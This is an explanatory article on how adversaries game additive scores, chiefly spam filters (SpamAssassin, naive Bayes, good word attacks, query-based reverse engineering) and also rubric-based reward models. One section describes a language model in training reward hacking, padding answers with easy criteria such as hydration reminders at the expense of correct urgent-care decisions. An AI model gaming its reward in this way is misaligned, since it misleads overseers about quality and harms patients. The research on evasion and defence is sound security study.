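# Adversarial manipulation of additively scored classifiers and reward models

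## What is an additive score, and why can one signal cancel another?

Many automated systems judge an input by adding up points, and the total is called an additive score. A spam filter adds points for suspicious phrases, subtracts points for signs of a trustworthy sender, and compares the total with a cut-off. In one common way of training language models, a second model checks an answer against a list of criteria, and the answer's reward is the total of the points for the criteria it meets. An adversary manipulates an additive score by changing the input to get the total they want while keeping what the designers were trying to catch. Often the easiest way is to add something else to the input whose points offset the points for what the designers were trying to catch.

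A signal is any measurable property of the input, such as a word, a mail header or a piece of advice in an answer. Machine-learning papers usually call it a feature, and in a rubric (a marking checklist) it is a criterion. The weight of a signal is the number of points that it adds or takes away. In symbols:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the value of signal i, often 1 for present and 0 for absent, and wᵢ is its weight. The threshold is the score at which the decision changes. The margin is the distance between an input's score and the threshold, which is how far an adversary has to move the score.

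### The same sum in three systems

Apache SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, is a clear example of an additive score. It runs many tests on each message, adds the scores of the tests that match, and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold (Apache SpamAssassin, *Adjusting Rule Scores*). The default threshold is 5.0 points, and a test's score can be positive or negative (Apache SpamAssassin manual, *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*).

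Apache SpamAssassin publishes its weights in the *SpamAssassin score file*. In an installation that also uses network lookups and a statistical filter trained on words, the test for the greeting "Dear Friend" adds 2.577 points and the test for replica watches adds 3.775. The statistical filter itself adds 3.5 points when it rates a message as near-certain spam and 0.8 for a rating in the middle, and it subtracts 1.9 when it rates a message as near-certain legitimate mail.

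A message that opens with "Dear Friend", sells replica watches and gets a middling rating from the word filter scores 2.577 + 3.775 + 0.8 = 7.152. This is 2.152 above the threshold, so SpamAssassin flags it. If the sender pastes in enough ordinary business prose to bring the word filter's rating down to near-certain legitimate, the score becomes 2.577 + 3.775 − 1.9 = 4.452, and the message goes through. The tests for the greeting and the watches still match and still count in full, because the sender changed only the word filter's term in the sum. Adding favourable signals to cancel unfavourable ones that remain in the message is called offsetting.

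A filter's false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages it marks as spam, and its false negative rate is the share of spam it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate. Most people mind losing a real message much more than seeing an unwanted one, as jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* points out, so operators choose thresholds that let some spam pass. SpamAssassin's default weights are tuned for roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages. A spammer who offsets one signal with another produces false negatives, which operators already tolerate to some extent.

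It would be easy to take the points system for an engineer's convenience. But statistical classifiers arrive at the same form from probability theory, and Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, set out how. A naive Bayes filter starts from the odds that any message is spam. For each word in the message, it multiplies those odds by a ratio: how often the word occurs in spam, divided by how often it occurs in legitimate mail. (The "naive" part is the assumption that, within each class of mail, words occur independently of one another.) Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

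log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

Each term in the sum on the right is a weight. Words that are more common in spam get positive weights, and words that are more common in legitimate mail get negative ones. For example, with made-up numbers, a word that occurs twenty times as often in spam has a weight of about 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20), and a word four times as common in legitimate mail has a weight of about −1.4. If the odds start even, one word of the first kind and three of the second give a total of about −1.2, so the filter's estimated odds are roughly three to one that the message is legitimate. That inference is reasonable when people are writing mail as they ordinarily do, but not when the sender picks words for their weights.

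Lowd and Meek's other filter, which they call a maximum entropy filter, is a logistic regression model. It also has a set of weights and a threshold, but it gets the weights differently. Naive Bayes derives them from a model of how each class of mail is made up, while logistic regression uses the weights that best predict the labels on the training messages. Lowd and Meek's filters could draw on just under 290,000 signals, so an attacker has many to search for a favourable one.

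The most recent of the three systems is a reward for training. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can often check whether mathematics or code is correct, but no such program exists for medical advice or essays, so developers have turned to rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and a language model judge answers yes or no on each. One version of the method adds up the weighted verdicts and normalises the total, while another asks the judge for a single overall score based on the whole list. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default in this line of work. It also points out that when the judge gives graded scores, the gap between meeting a criterion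 and missing it can be wider for some criteria than for others, so equal weights don't guarantee equal contributions.

A spammer wants a low score, but training moves a policy towards a high reward. Training also uses the total itself, rather than checking it against a threshold as a spam filter does, so every extra point adds to the reward.

### Compensation and conjunction

In a weighted sum, one more unit of signal i changes the total by wᵢ, whatever the other signals are. Adding wᵢ/wⱼ units of signal j therefore always makes up for losing one unit of signal i, a property called compensation. Averages have this property too, because an average over a fixed list of signals is the sum divided by a constant.

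When scores are added or averaged, a high mark can make up for a low one. If a course averages two exams and the pass mark is 60, a candidate with 95 on one and 35 on the other passes with 65. In *Aggregation as Unsupervised Learning and its Evaluation*, Ulan, Löwe and colleagues (2021) contrast this with a driving licence that requires both a theory test and a driving test, where a high theory mark can't make up for failing the driving test. They call such a rule conjunctive because it behaves like a logical AND, and its result can never be higher than the lowest input. One conjunctive rule takes the minimum of the marks, which would give the candidate above a 35. Another multiplies marks that run from 0 to 1, so a single zero makes the result zero.

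Applied to a detector, the licence rule would require a message to be clean on every test, so the detector would flag it if any one test fired. The advert for watches would then be flagged however much business prose its sender added, but so would an honest letter that began "Dear Friend".

Rubric rewards show why a high score on one criterion should sometimes not compensate for a low score on another. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) observes that a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory", so good performance on additional criteria can offset failure on the essential ones, even though the rubric is meant to put the essential ones first. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that clinical advice that is wrong about whether a patient needs an ambulance should not be able to make up for it with advice nobody asked for. A weighted sum allows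 this because it treats the need for an ambulance as one item among thirty.

### Why designers add anyway

Additive scores are easy to fit. The SpamAssassin project set many of its default weights by running a perceptron, a simple procedure for learning the weights in this kind of sum, on collections of sorted mail. When labelled data are missing, experts can set the weights by hand, as Ulan and colleagues note of weighted averages in general.

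Additive scores are also easy to read and repair. SpamAssassin lists the matching tests in each message's header. Its guide gives the example of a spam message that scored only 1.3 against a threshold of 9.0. The matching test with the most weight was the one for "!!!" in the subject line, so the administrator searches the stored mail for other messages that match it. If the test matches 300 spam messages and 3 legitimate ones, it is a strong indicator at that site, and the administrator can double its weight with one line in a configuration file. According to the guide, that alone would not have caught the message, but the administrator can see what each change does. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes rubric rewards as similarly readable, because people can inspect them criterion by criterion, unlike a reward model that returns one opaque number.

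The strongest reason is probably tolerance of noise. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting*, for postgraduate medical exams in the UK, reports that assessment specialists tend to prefer fully compensatory pass marks because each item carries measurement error. Suppose an exam has twenty items and a fully competent candidate has a 5% chance of failing each one through bad luck. If the candidate must pass all twenty, the chance of passing is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. With a pass mark on the total, one or two unlucky items hardly matter.

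Apache SpamAssassin's *What is SpamAssassin?* makes the same case for its filter, saying that any single test may misjudge a message but the combined score is "terribly difficult to fool". This is fair when tests err by accident and more or less independently, since some errors will raise the total and others lower it. It doesn't hold when a sender arranges for the errors to fall on one side. Other signals can outweigh one mistaken test on an honest letter, but they can also outweigh two correct tests on the watch seller's message, because the total alone doesn't show which signals were mistakes. A mild form of this can occur without any cheating in a practical exam with many stations, where a candidate could in principle earn enough marks at a few stations to pass after failing most of the rest.

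### Offsetting, disguise and corrupted training data

Offsetting is one of several ways to beat a spam filter, and each changes a different part of the formula. Lowd and Meek mention spammers who write "vi@gra" so that the filter no longer finds the word it has learned to penalise. This removes an incriminating signal by setting its xᵢ to zero. An offsetting spammer leaves that xᵢ alone and raises some other xⱼ that has a favourable weight. Someone who corrupts the training data changes the weights instead. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled, and they note that some users may mislabel mail maliciously. With enough false labels, a word from spam could end up with a weight that counts toward legitimate mail.

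The distinction matters because a defence against one method often fails against another. A filter can learn to recognise disguised spellings. SpamAssassin, for example, has a test for mangled versions of "pharmacy" that adds 1.353 points, so the disguise itself becomes a signal of spam. Such a test has no effect on a correctly spelled message padded with four paragraphs of office chatter. A spammer can also combine the methods, and the message then needs less padding.

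### Two kinds of adversary

The familiar adversary is a person who sends inputs to a classifier to get a particular verdict. A spammer must keep the advert readable but can vary nearly everything else. Spammers can also react to what the filter's makers do, and the makers know it. In May 2003, David shared a configuration in *Negative scores*, a post to a mailing list about mail filtering, that set most negative weights to zero because spammers were exploiting them. A comment in SpamAssassin's score file gives similar reasoning for SPF, a system in which a domain publishes which servers may send its mail. A valid SPF record earns a thousandth of a point because a larger credit would probably lead more spammers to set up valid records.

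The other adversary is a language model in training, which can exploit the score without anyone intending it. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is the sum of each criterion's weight times the probability that the policy meets it. Each criterion therefore adds reward at a rate set by its weight, however hard it is to meet. In the example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care adds as much reward as a reminder to drink enough water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the model can't reliably do, while its earlier training already lets it produce the reminder easily. The objective doesn't favour the decision, so training can raise the expected reward just as well by producing more reminders. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of where training will end up. Researchers call it reward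 hacking when the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls.

"Adversary" is a slightly odd word for the second case, but the arithmetic is the same, and the policy has some advantages over the spammer. It gets a numerical reward for every answer, while a spammer with a test account learns only whether a message got through. The training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* produced 153,600 scored answers, from 300 steps with 64 prompts per batch and 8 answers per prompt. The policy can also keep gaining from easy criteria until it has met them all, whereas further padding gains a spam message nothing once its score has dropped below 5.0.

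## How much does an adversary have to add?

A message gets past an additive filter when its sender adds favourable signals worth more than its margin. Suppose the filter flags every message with a score of T or more, and a message scores S, so its margin m is S − T. The sender can add n signals with weights −a₁, −a₂, …, −aₙ, where every a is a positive number. Each addition lowers the score by its a, so the message passes exactly when

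sum of the a's that the sender adds > m

This is the offset condition, and it does not depend on which signals the incriminating points came from. A message that scores 7.0 from one strong signal needs as much padding as one that scores 7.0 from nine weak signals.

If all the signals are equally easy to add, the sender should start with the largest a and work down. The k signals with the largest a's lower the score at least as much as any other k signals, so the minimum number of additions is the smallest k for which the k largest a's sum to more than m.

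### A worked example

If a filter flags mail at 5.0 or more, a message that scores 7.0 has a margin of 2.0. In one version of the filter, the sender can add four signals, with weights of −1.2, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.3. In another, the sender can add ten signals with weights of −0.25 each. These weights total −2.5 in both versions.

| Signals added | Score with uneven weights | Score with even weights |
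|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 4.8 (passes) | 6.25 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 8 | – | 5.0 (still flagged) |
| 9 | – | 4.75 (passes) |

The total weight of the signals a sender can add determines whether evasion is possible. With 2.5 points available, a message that scores 7.5 or more stays flagged in either version, even if its sender adds everything. Evasion takes fewer additions when a few signals carry most of that total, which is why the sender needs three in one version and nine in the other.

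In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) express the second point as a bound. They studied Drebin, an Android malware detector that adds up weighted signals from an app's code and permissions list. If an attacker changes K signals, the average fall in the score per change can't exceed the mean of the K largest weights (ignoring their signs), which is at most the largest weight. In the example, the three largest uneven weights average 0.73 points per addition, while the even weights never give more than 0.25. Demontis and colleagues conclude that designers should spread weight over many signals.

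### What each addition costs

Additions usually differ in cost. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigns each change its own cost. The sender looks for the set of additions that satisfies the offset condition at the lowest total cost, and makes them only if that total is less than V, the value of getting the message through.

Suppose in the uneven version of the filter, adding the −0.4 signal takes 3 units and adding each of the others takes 1. The sender should skip the −0.4 signal and add −1.2, −0.6 and −0.3, which brings the score to 4.9 and uses 3 units. Adding the three strongest signals would have taken 5 units.

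Choosing the signals that take off the most points per unit of effort doesn't always minimize the sender's total effort, because the sender can't add part of a signal. Suppose the margin is 2.0 points, and one signal takes off 1.5 points for 1 unit of effort while another takes off 2.1 points for 2 units. The first takes off more points per unit but isn't enough on its own. A sender who adds it and then needs the second as well uses 3 units, when the second alone would have been enough for 2.

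Finding the least an attacker must add is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This does little to protect defenders, because an attacker can get as close to the exact answer as they like. Dalvi and colleagues do so by rounding the weights to a grid and building up the solution signal by signal. Their method computed a disguise in under 5 milliseconds per email when every added word counted the same, and in around 500 when longer words counted more.

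They also prove a quick test for identifying messages that aren't worth disguising. Let r be the largest number of points that any signal takes off per unit of cost. An adversary who will spend less than V can't take off more than r × V points, so a message with a larger margin isn't worth disguising. If a spammer will spend up to 20 units and no signal takes off more than 0.25 points per unit, the spammer can't disguise any message with a margin above 5.0.

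Cost also includes damage to what the adversary is trying to deliver. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measures cost from the message that would sell the product best, so removing the product's name has a higher cost than removing most other words. Some favourable signals are incompatible with the adversary's purpose. For example, an advert that has to link to a shop can't earn points for containing no links. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) assigns an infinite cost to signals the adversary can't change and leaves them out of the search. The total in the offset condition should therefore count only the signals that an adversary can add and still get what they want.

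Adding signals to malware is usually much easier than removing them. Demontis and colleagues point out that an app works just as before if its author requests an extra permission or puts a web address in code that never runs. Removing a permission disables whatever needed it, and hiding a suspicious system call may require other calls that look suspicious too. Adding signals also becomes harder if the detector checks only code the app can reach. The attacker then has to alter reachable code without breaking the app, and may not manage this for many signals.

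### The adversarial classification game

The offset condition describes one move by one side. Dalvi and colleagues model the whole contest as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones, and its loss for flagging a legitimate message is 10, 100 or 1,000 times its loss for missing a spam message. Adversary gains when spam passes and loses a little for each change it makes. Dalvi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone, exists when each change either carries a fixed loss or is impossible. Computing equilibria is generally intractable, so they have the players take turns instead. Classifier trains a naive Bayes filter on untouched mail, Adversary computes the disguise with the smallest total loss for each spam message, and Classifier responds.

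The new filter assumes that spammers add no more than they need to. Their disguised messages then fall just under the threshold, and undoing any single change would put them back over. For each incoming message, the filter looks for spam messages that would become exactly this one if disguised with the least change, and adds their probability to the probability that a spammer wrote the message as it stands. A message that only just passes because of a few strongly favourable words therefore becomes more suspicious.

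Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list, with up to twenty words added to each. The ordinary filter missed all 481. At the lowest penalty for flagging legitimate mail, the new filter missed 93, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed before any words were added. The recovery is impressive, but the conditions were favorable, since each player knew the other's costs and the simulated spammer used exactly the strategy the filter expected. Repeated rounds also didn't lead to a stable outcome. Words that spammers used heavily stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail, so spammers dropped them, and then the words began to count as signs of legitimate mail again.

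### Full weights, a substitute or a guess

Adversaries differ in how much they know. SpamAssassin's default weights are public, so anyone can calculate most of a message's score in advance. The contribution of each site's word filter is harder to predict because the filter learns from that site's own mail. Demontis and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to get hold of a malware detector's trained weights, but they use this case to find out how much harm an attack could do at worst.

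An attacker who doesn't know the weights can estimate them, and the better the estimates, the fewer changes they waste. If the attacker knows which signals and learning method Drebin uses, they can collect other malicious and harmless apps, train a substitute detector on them, and use its weights to plan the attack. An attacker who doesn't know the learning method can still estimate each weight as the share of malicious apps with the signal minus the share of harmless apps with it.

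How many extra signals a sender has to add because of a bad estimate depends on the weights. In the worked example, a sender who gets the order of the uneven weights backwards adds −0.3, −0.4 and −0.6, reaches 5.7, and has to add the fourth signal as well, which is one more than the minimum. With the even weights, the order makes no difference, so the sender needs to know only which signals count in their favour. A wrong order would lead to far more extra additions in a filter with a handful of strong signals among thousands of weak ones.

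### What yes-or-no verdicts reveal

Some adversaries can see only a classifier's verdicts. Lowd and Meek study how many verdicts they need for a task called adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE), which is to find an input that passes while detracting little from the adversary's goal. This doesn't require reconstructing the classifier. The adversary knows what the signals are and how much each change detracts from that goal. They start with one flagged input and one that passed, and can submit any input to learn whether the classifier flags it. The classifier stays fixed throughout.

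A family of classifiers is "ACRE learnable" if some method always finds the lowest-cost passing input with a polynomial number of queries, meaning that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of signals and of the length of a full description of the classifier and the two starting inputs. The family is "ACRE k-learnable" if some method, under the same query limit, always finds a passing input whose cost is at most k times the lowest.

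For signals that can take any numerical value, additive classifiers give way almost completely. If every unit of change in a signal has a fixed cost, the cheapest evasion changes only one signal, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost, because money spent on any other signal would buy more there. The adversary finds it in three steps:

1. Start from the flagged input and change its values one at a time to match the input that passed. With n signals, the verdict must flip within n queries, and the value that flipped it belongs to a signal with some weight.
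2. Adjust that signal by repeated halving until the input sits almost exactly at the threshold.
3. From a point a known distance from the threshold, move each other signal until the verdict flips. The further it has to move, the smaller its weight.

Lowd and Meek prove that this brings the adversary's cost within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the minimum. The number of queries per signal grows only logarithmically with 1/ε and with the ratio between the weights.

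Words in an email are either present or absent, which makes their weights harder to measure. An adversary can detect a small weight only when the other signals leave the score almost exactly at the threshold. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given signal can ever change the classification is NP-complete.

The adversary doesn't need to know the filter's weights. If every change counts equally, they can start from a message that passes the filter and list its differences from the spam they want to send. They undo each difference that isn't needed to pass, then replace pairs of differences with one new change wherever the message would still pass, and repeat until neither step helps. The final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If it had more, some change in the best solution would lower the spam score at least as much as two of the adversary's changes combined,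 and the method would already have made that swap. Lowd and Meek prove this factor of two only for changes that count equally.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on the two filters they had trained on Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median attack took 261,000 queries and 23 changes against the naive Bayes filter, and 119,000 queries and 10 changes against the maximum entropy filter. They attribute the difference to the maximum entropy filter's larger number of heavy weights, which is again the effect of concentration. No attack needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the adversary never found a first word that changed the verdict. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median fell to 25,000 queries for naive Bayes and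 10,000 for maximum entropy.

Nelson and colleagues showed that an adversary doesn't need to learn the weights for numerical signals either. In their method, the adversary picks an amount of change and applies all of it to each signal separately. If the classifier flags every one of these inputs, no mixture of changes adding up to that amount can pass, so the adversary tries a larger amount, and otherwise a smaller one. With D signals and L rounds of halving the range of possible amounts, this takes on the order of L + √L × D queries, compared with L × D for Lowd and Meek's method. Narrowing a thousandfold range to within 1% takes 10 rounds, so with 1,000 signals the count falls from about 10,000 to about 3,200, ignoring constant factors.

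The method also works on any detector whose flagged inputs form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. This includes a detector that flags an input only when several additive scores all exceed their thresholds. For this wider family, Nelson and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries. They also show that the number of queries needed can become exponential if the change to the input is measured by straight-line distance instead of a sum over signals.

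### The price of getting caught

These theorems count all queries alike, but a query that gets an account suspended costs more than one that passes unnoticed. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose a different measure:

cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

When Debenedetti and colleagues ran existing attacks on an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged, meaning they fell in the class the attacker wanted to avoid. An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by approaching the threshold from the safe side. A spammer, for example, could start with a heavily padded message and remove one signal at a time, so that the filter flags only the last attempt. The team's versions of the image attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but sometimes far more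 unflagged ones. One version cut flagged queries by less than a factor of two and made at least 350 times as many unflagged queries.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adds that the stealthy attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that those queries cost money. Both objections apply to a monitored service, but not to a spammer who runs a private copy of the filter. The number of queries is not always an obstacle either. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that three rival laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for roughly sixteen million exchanges with its model Claude, in order to copy Claude's abilities.

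A service could also decline to give verdicts on inputs close to the threshold. Gaikwad shows that this helps against adversaries who already know the classifier, because they can't confirm that a borderline input passes, but that it can backfire against those still learning it, because they can infer from each refusal that the threshold is near. In the worst case, refusing near the threshold instead of at random reduces the number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary with error rate ε from proportional to 1/ε to proportional to log(1/ε). Most of this disadvantage disappears for additive scores, because Gaikwad finds that, with linear classifiers and well-behaved distributions of inputs, adversaries can locate the boundary about as fast from verdicts alone.

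### Where the offset condition fails

The condition assumes that each signal changes the score by the same amount whatever else is in the message. Suppose the filter with uneven weights also adds 1.0 point whenever the −0.6 and −0.4 signals occur together. The three strongest signals now bring the score to 5.8 instead of 4.8, and adding the fourth lowers it only to 5.5. Adding the strongest signals first therefore no longer evades the filter, but adding the −1.2, −0.6 and −0.3 signals does, because they avoid the combination and bring the score to 4.9.

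More complicated interactions can defeat reverse engineering too. Lowd and Meek describe a rule that flags every input except two. Knowing one of the two doesn't help an adversary find the other, except by luck or by trying an exponential number of inputs. A spam filter that passed only two possible messages would be useless, however. A rule that flags any input containing one particular combination of signals is much easier to reverse engineer, because the adversary can work it out in n queries by changing one signal at a time.

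A cap on favourable points limits the adversary more directly. If favourable signals can subtract at most 1.5 points in total, the example message can't score below 5.5, however much its sender adds. Messages with margins under 1.5 can still get through.

If no word has a negative weight, the sender can't lower the score by adding words and has to remove or disguise something instead. This protection depends on the score being a plain sum. If the filter divides the total by the length of the message, adding neutral words lowers the score. For example, a 100-word message with 7.0 points per hundred words drops to about 4.7 when the sender adds 50 words with zero weight.

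## What happened when spammers added signs of legitimate mail?

In a good word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to get past a spam filter. Spammers were already doing this when Lowd and Meek measured how many words it takes. They trained naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before May 2004, then tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first days of May.

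Lowd and Meek set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 10% of legitimate mail. That is far more than a real service would accept, but part of the 10% comes from users who mislabelled messages or disagreed about what counts as spam. When they briefly tried a rate of 5%, the attacks worked even better, presumably because spam exceeds a higher threshold by a smaller margin.

To compare the two filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then reduces that message's margin by 1%, and adding words whose weights total −1 gets about half of all blocked spam past the filter.

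### Guessing the words, and testing them

A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words will lower a message's spam score. Random dictionary words tended to raise it, with a slightly positive average weight in both filters. Adding 132 of them to a message would have doubled the median margin in the naive Bayes filter. Spammers had been putting random words in their mail for some time, so an unusual word was more likely to come from spam than from a real correspondent.

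Frequent English words did better, but not by enough to be practical. Lowd and Meek took them from Reuters news, written and spoken British English, and 1992 posts on the discussion network Usenet. Depending on the word source and the filter, the median message needed between 845 and 2,110 of these words to get past the filter. Many of them are common in spam too, so their weights are close to zero.

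The best guesses came from ranking words by how often they occur in ordinary English relative to spam, which anyone can collect. This is close to how a naive Bayes filter calculates its weights. The median message then needed as few as 112 words to pass the naive Bayes filter and 149 to pass the maximum entropy filter. These figures assume that the spammer picked the right source for each filter. The Reuters list was the best against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where it took 735 words. The reverse was true of the Usenet list. All the figures for guessed words are calculated from average weights, not counted from messages that got through.

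A spammer who can send test messages can use them to find words that get spam past the filter. The spammer first changes a message one word at a time until it is only just over the spam threshold, much as in Lowd and Meek's reverse-engineering method. The spammer then adds each dictionary word to that message in turn and keeps the words that make it pass. To find the strongest of these, the spammer adds an incriminating word to the same message and checks which of the kept words still make it pass, which means they outweigh the incriminating word. Repeating this with other incriminating words narrows the list.

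| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Never enough | Never enough | 0 |
| Frequent English words | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 | 0 |
| Frequent in English, rare in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 | 0 |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | About 3,100 and 4,300 |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 | 9 | About 62,000 and 69,000 |

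With testing, adding about 30 words got half of the blocked spam past either filter. Whether the tests are worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million emails delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to exploit

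The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but a spammer who could test words needed only about a third as many to get past it as to get past naive Bayes. Its most favourable weight was −0.63, so a single signal could remove nearly two thirds of the median margin. Naive Bayes's most favourable weight was −0.13, so the median message needed at least eight signals to get through.

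The likely reason is how the filters learn. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately. If ten words tend to occur together in adverts for loans, it counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence. A typical spam message therefore scores far above the threshold, and any one good word has a small effect by comparison. The maximum entropy filter sets its weights jointly, so it can put a lot of weight on the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail, and little on words that repeat the same evidence. This makes it more accurate on ordinary mail but also leaves a few very strong words for a spammer to find.

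A spammer can exploit heavily weighted words only after finding them. Without test messages, naive Bayes was generally easier to beat than the maximum entropy filter, since no ranked list needed more than 257 words. Lowd and Meek also trained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then took 60% to 100% more words, but still fewer than against naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

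### Retraining on the attack

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining of the filter effective. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can copy paragraphs from the web that are rich in words the filter associates with legitimate mail. The filter could also deliberately misclassify some messages to confuse a spammer who is testing it, but the spammer can repeat each test and take the majority result, and the errors would also hurt ordinary users.

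For the retraining experiment, the researchers split the test mail into two halves of 5,000 messages. In one half, they added random words from a list of 1,000 good words to each blocked spam message until it passed the filter or had 100 extra words. They then added this half to the original training data, copying the messages to give them more influence, and tested the retrained filters on the other half.

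Before retraining, adding the strongest words reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 87%, and adding words from either list reduced the amount that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99%. After retraining, naive Bayes blocked just as much spam with the added words as without them. Maximum entropy blocked about 0.3% less spam with words from one list and about 1% less with words from the other. Retraining did not make either filter noticeably worse at blocking unmodified spam.

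This result is strong for words the filter has already seen in spam, but it doesn't show how well retrained filters would work if spammers looked for new words. Lowd and Meek only "assume (and hope!)" that retraining can be faster than that search. They also chose the number of copies by performance on test mail, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should. A filter that forgets old attacks may have to learn them again, as happened in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated contest.

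### Did the attack work in practice?

Experts disagreed for years about whether adding words could defeat a statistical filter. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies' opinions tended to favor their own products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that adding words worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had a stake, as the creator of POPFile, a free Bayesian filter.

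At a conference in 2004, he reported that in his own tests, adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of the modified messages past POPFile. He then sent 10,000 versions to one user, with a remote image in each so that he could tell which ones the user had opened. He used the results to train a second Bayesian filter to identify the words that helped, and ended up with a small set that could get the message through. The method requires sending a lot of mail to one person, and it fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

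In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu also got opposite results from two filters given the same message. They added between 10 and 400 words to a very short advert for spyware removal, making 1,000 versions at each of seven lengths. One filter, CRM114, flagged every version. Adding common English words even tended to raise the message's spam score, perhaps because some of them formed sequences that the filter had learned to associate with spam.

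The other filter, SpamBayes, can rate a message as spam, legitimate or unsure. With 50 common words added, it rated 984 of the 1,000 versions as unsure. With 100 words it rated 943 as legitimate, and with 200 it passed them all. It even passed 858 versions with 400 random dictionary words. This last result conflicts with the other studies, and Wittel and Wu suggest that differences in training mail or scoring methods may explain why.

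Training SpamBayes on the original advert helped very little. With 100 common words added, the number of versions that passed fell from 943 to 735, and with 200 added, all of them still passed. This is consistent with Lowd and Meek's success, because they retrained on messages that contained the added words. Training on the original advert doesn't weaken those words as evidence of legitimate mail.

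The exact numbers may not be reliable. Wittel and Wu used a single advert and said themselves that the attack needed a larger test. Graham-Cumming also reports the objection that their messages had hardly any header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. This makes SpamBayes look weaker than it would be on real mail. The objection applies less to Lowd and Meek, whose filters used many signals from the headers.

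A more basic disagreement is about whether spammers can know which words a filter counts as signs of legitimate mail. In 2002 Paul Graham, who popularised Bayesian spam filtering, argued that the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the vocabulary of their work, which differ for every recipient. His argument is good when a filter is trained on one person's mail, but much weaker for a shared filter, such as the ones Lowd and Meek trained on Hotmail data, because one list of words then works against every user. Wittel and Wu likewise expected organisations with a single shared filter to be easier targets.

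Graham-Cumming concluded that such attacks were real but "either impractical or defeatable", provided that operators retrain regularly and give spammers no feedback. The second condition is hard to meet at a public mail service, where a spammer can open an account and check its spam folder.

### One word repeated a thousand times

Even a filter trained on one person's mail can be vulnerable if it counts repeated words. SpamBayes counts a word once however often it occurs in a message, but POPFile counted every occurrence. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) added the word "one" 1,000 times to a pharmacy advert that POPFile had given a spam probability of 0.9998. The probability fell to about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹.

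The word "one" was almost neutral in that installation, with a rating of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam. Each occurrence lowers the log-odds score by the natural logarithm of 0.536/0.464, or about 0.143. The original advert scored about 8.67, so 61 occurrences would have brought it below even odds. A thousand occurrences lower the score by about 143, which gives almost exactly the probability that POPFile displayed. When a classifier counts every repetition of a signal, even a tiny favourable weight can outweigh everything else in the message.

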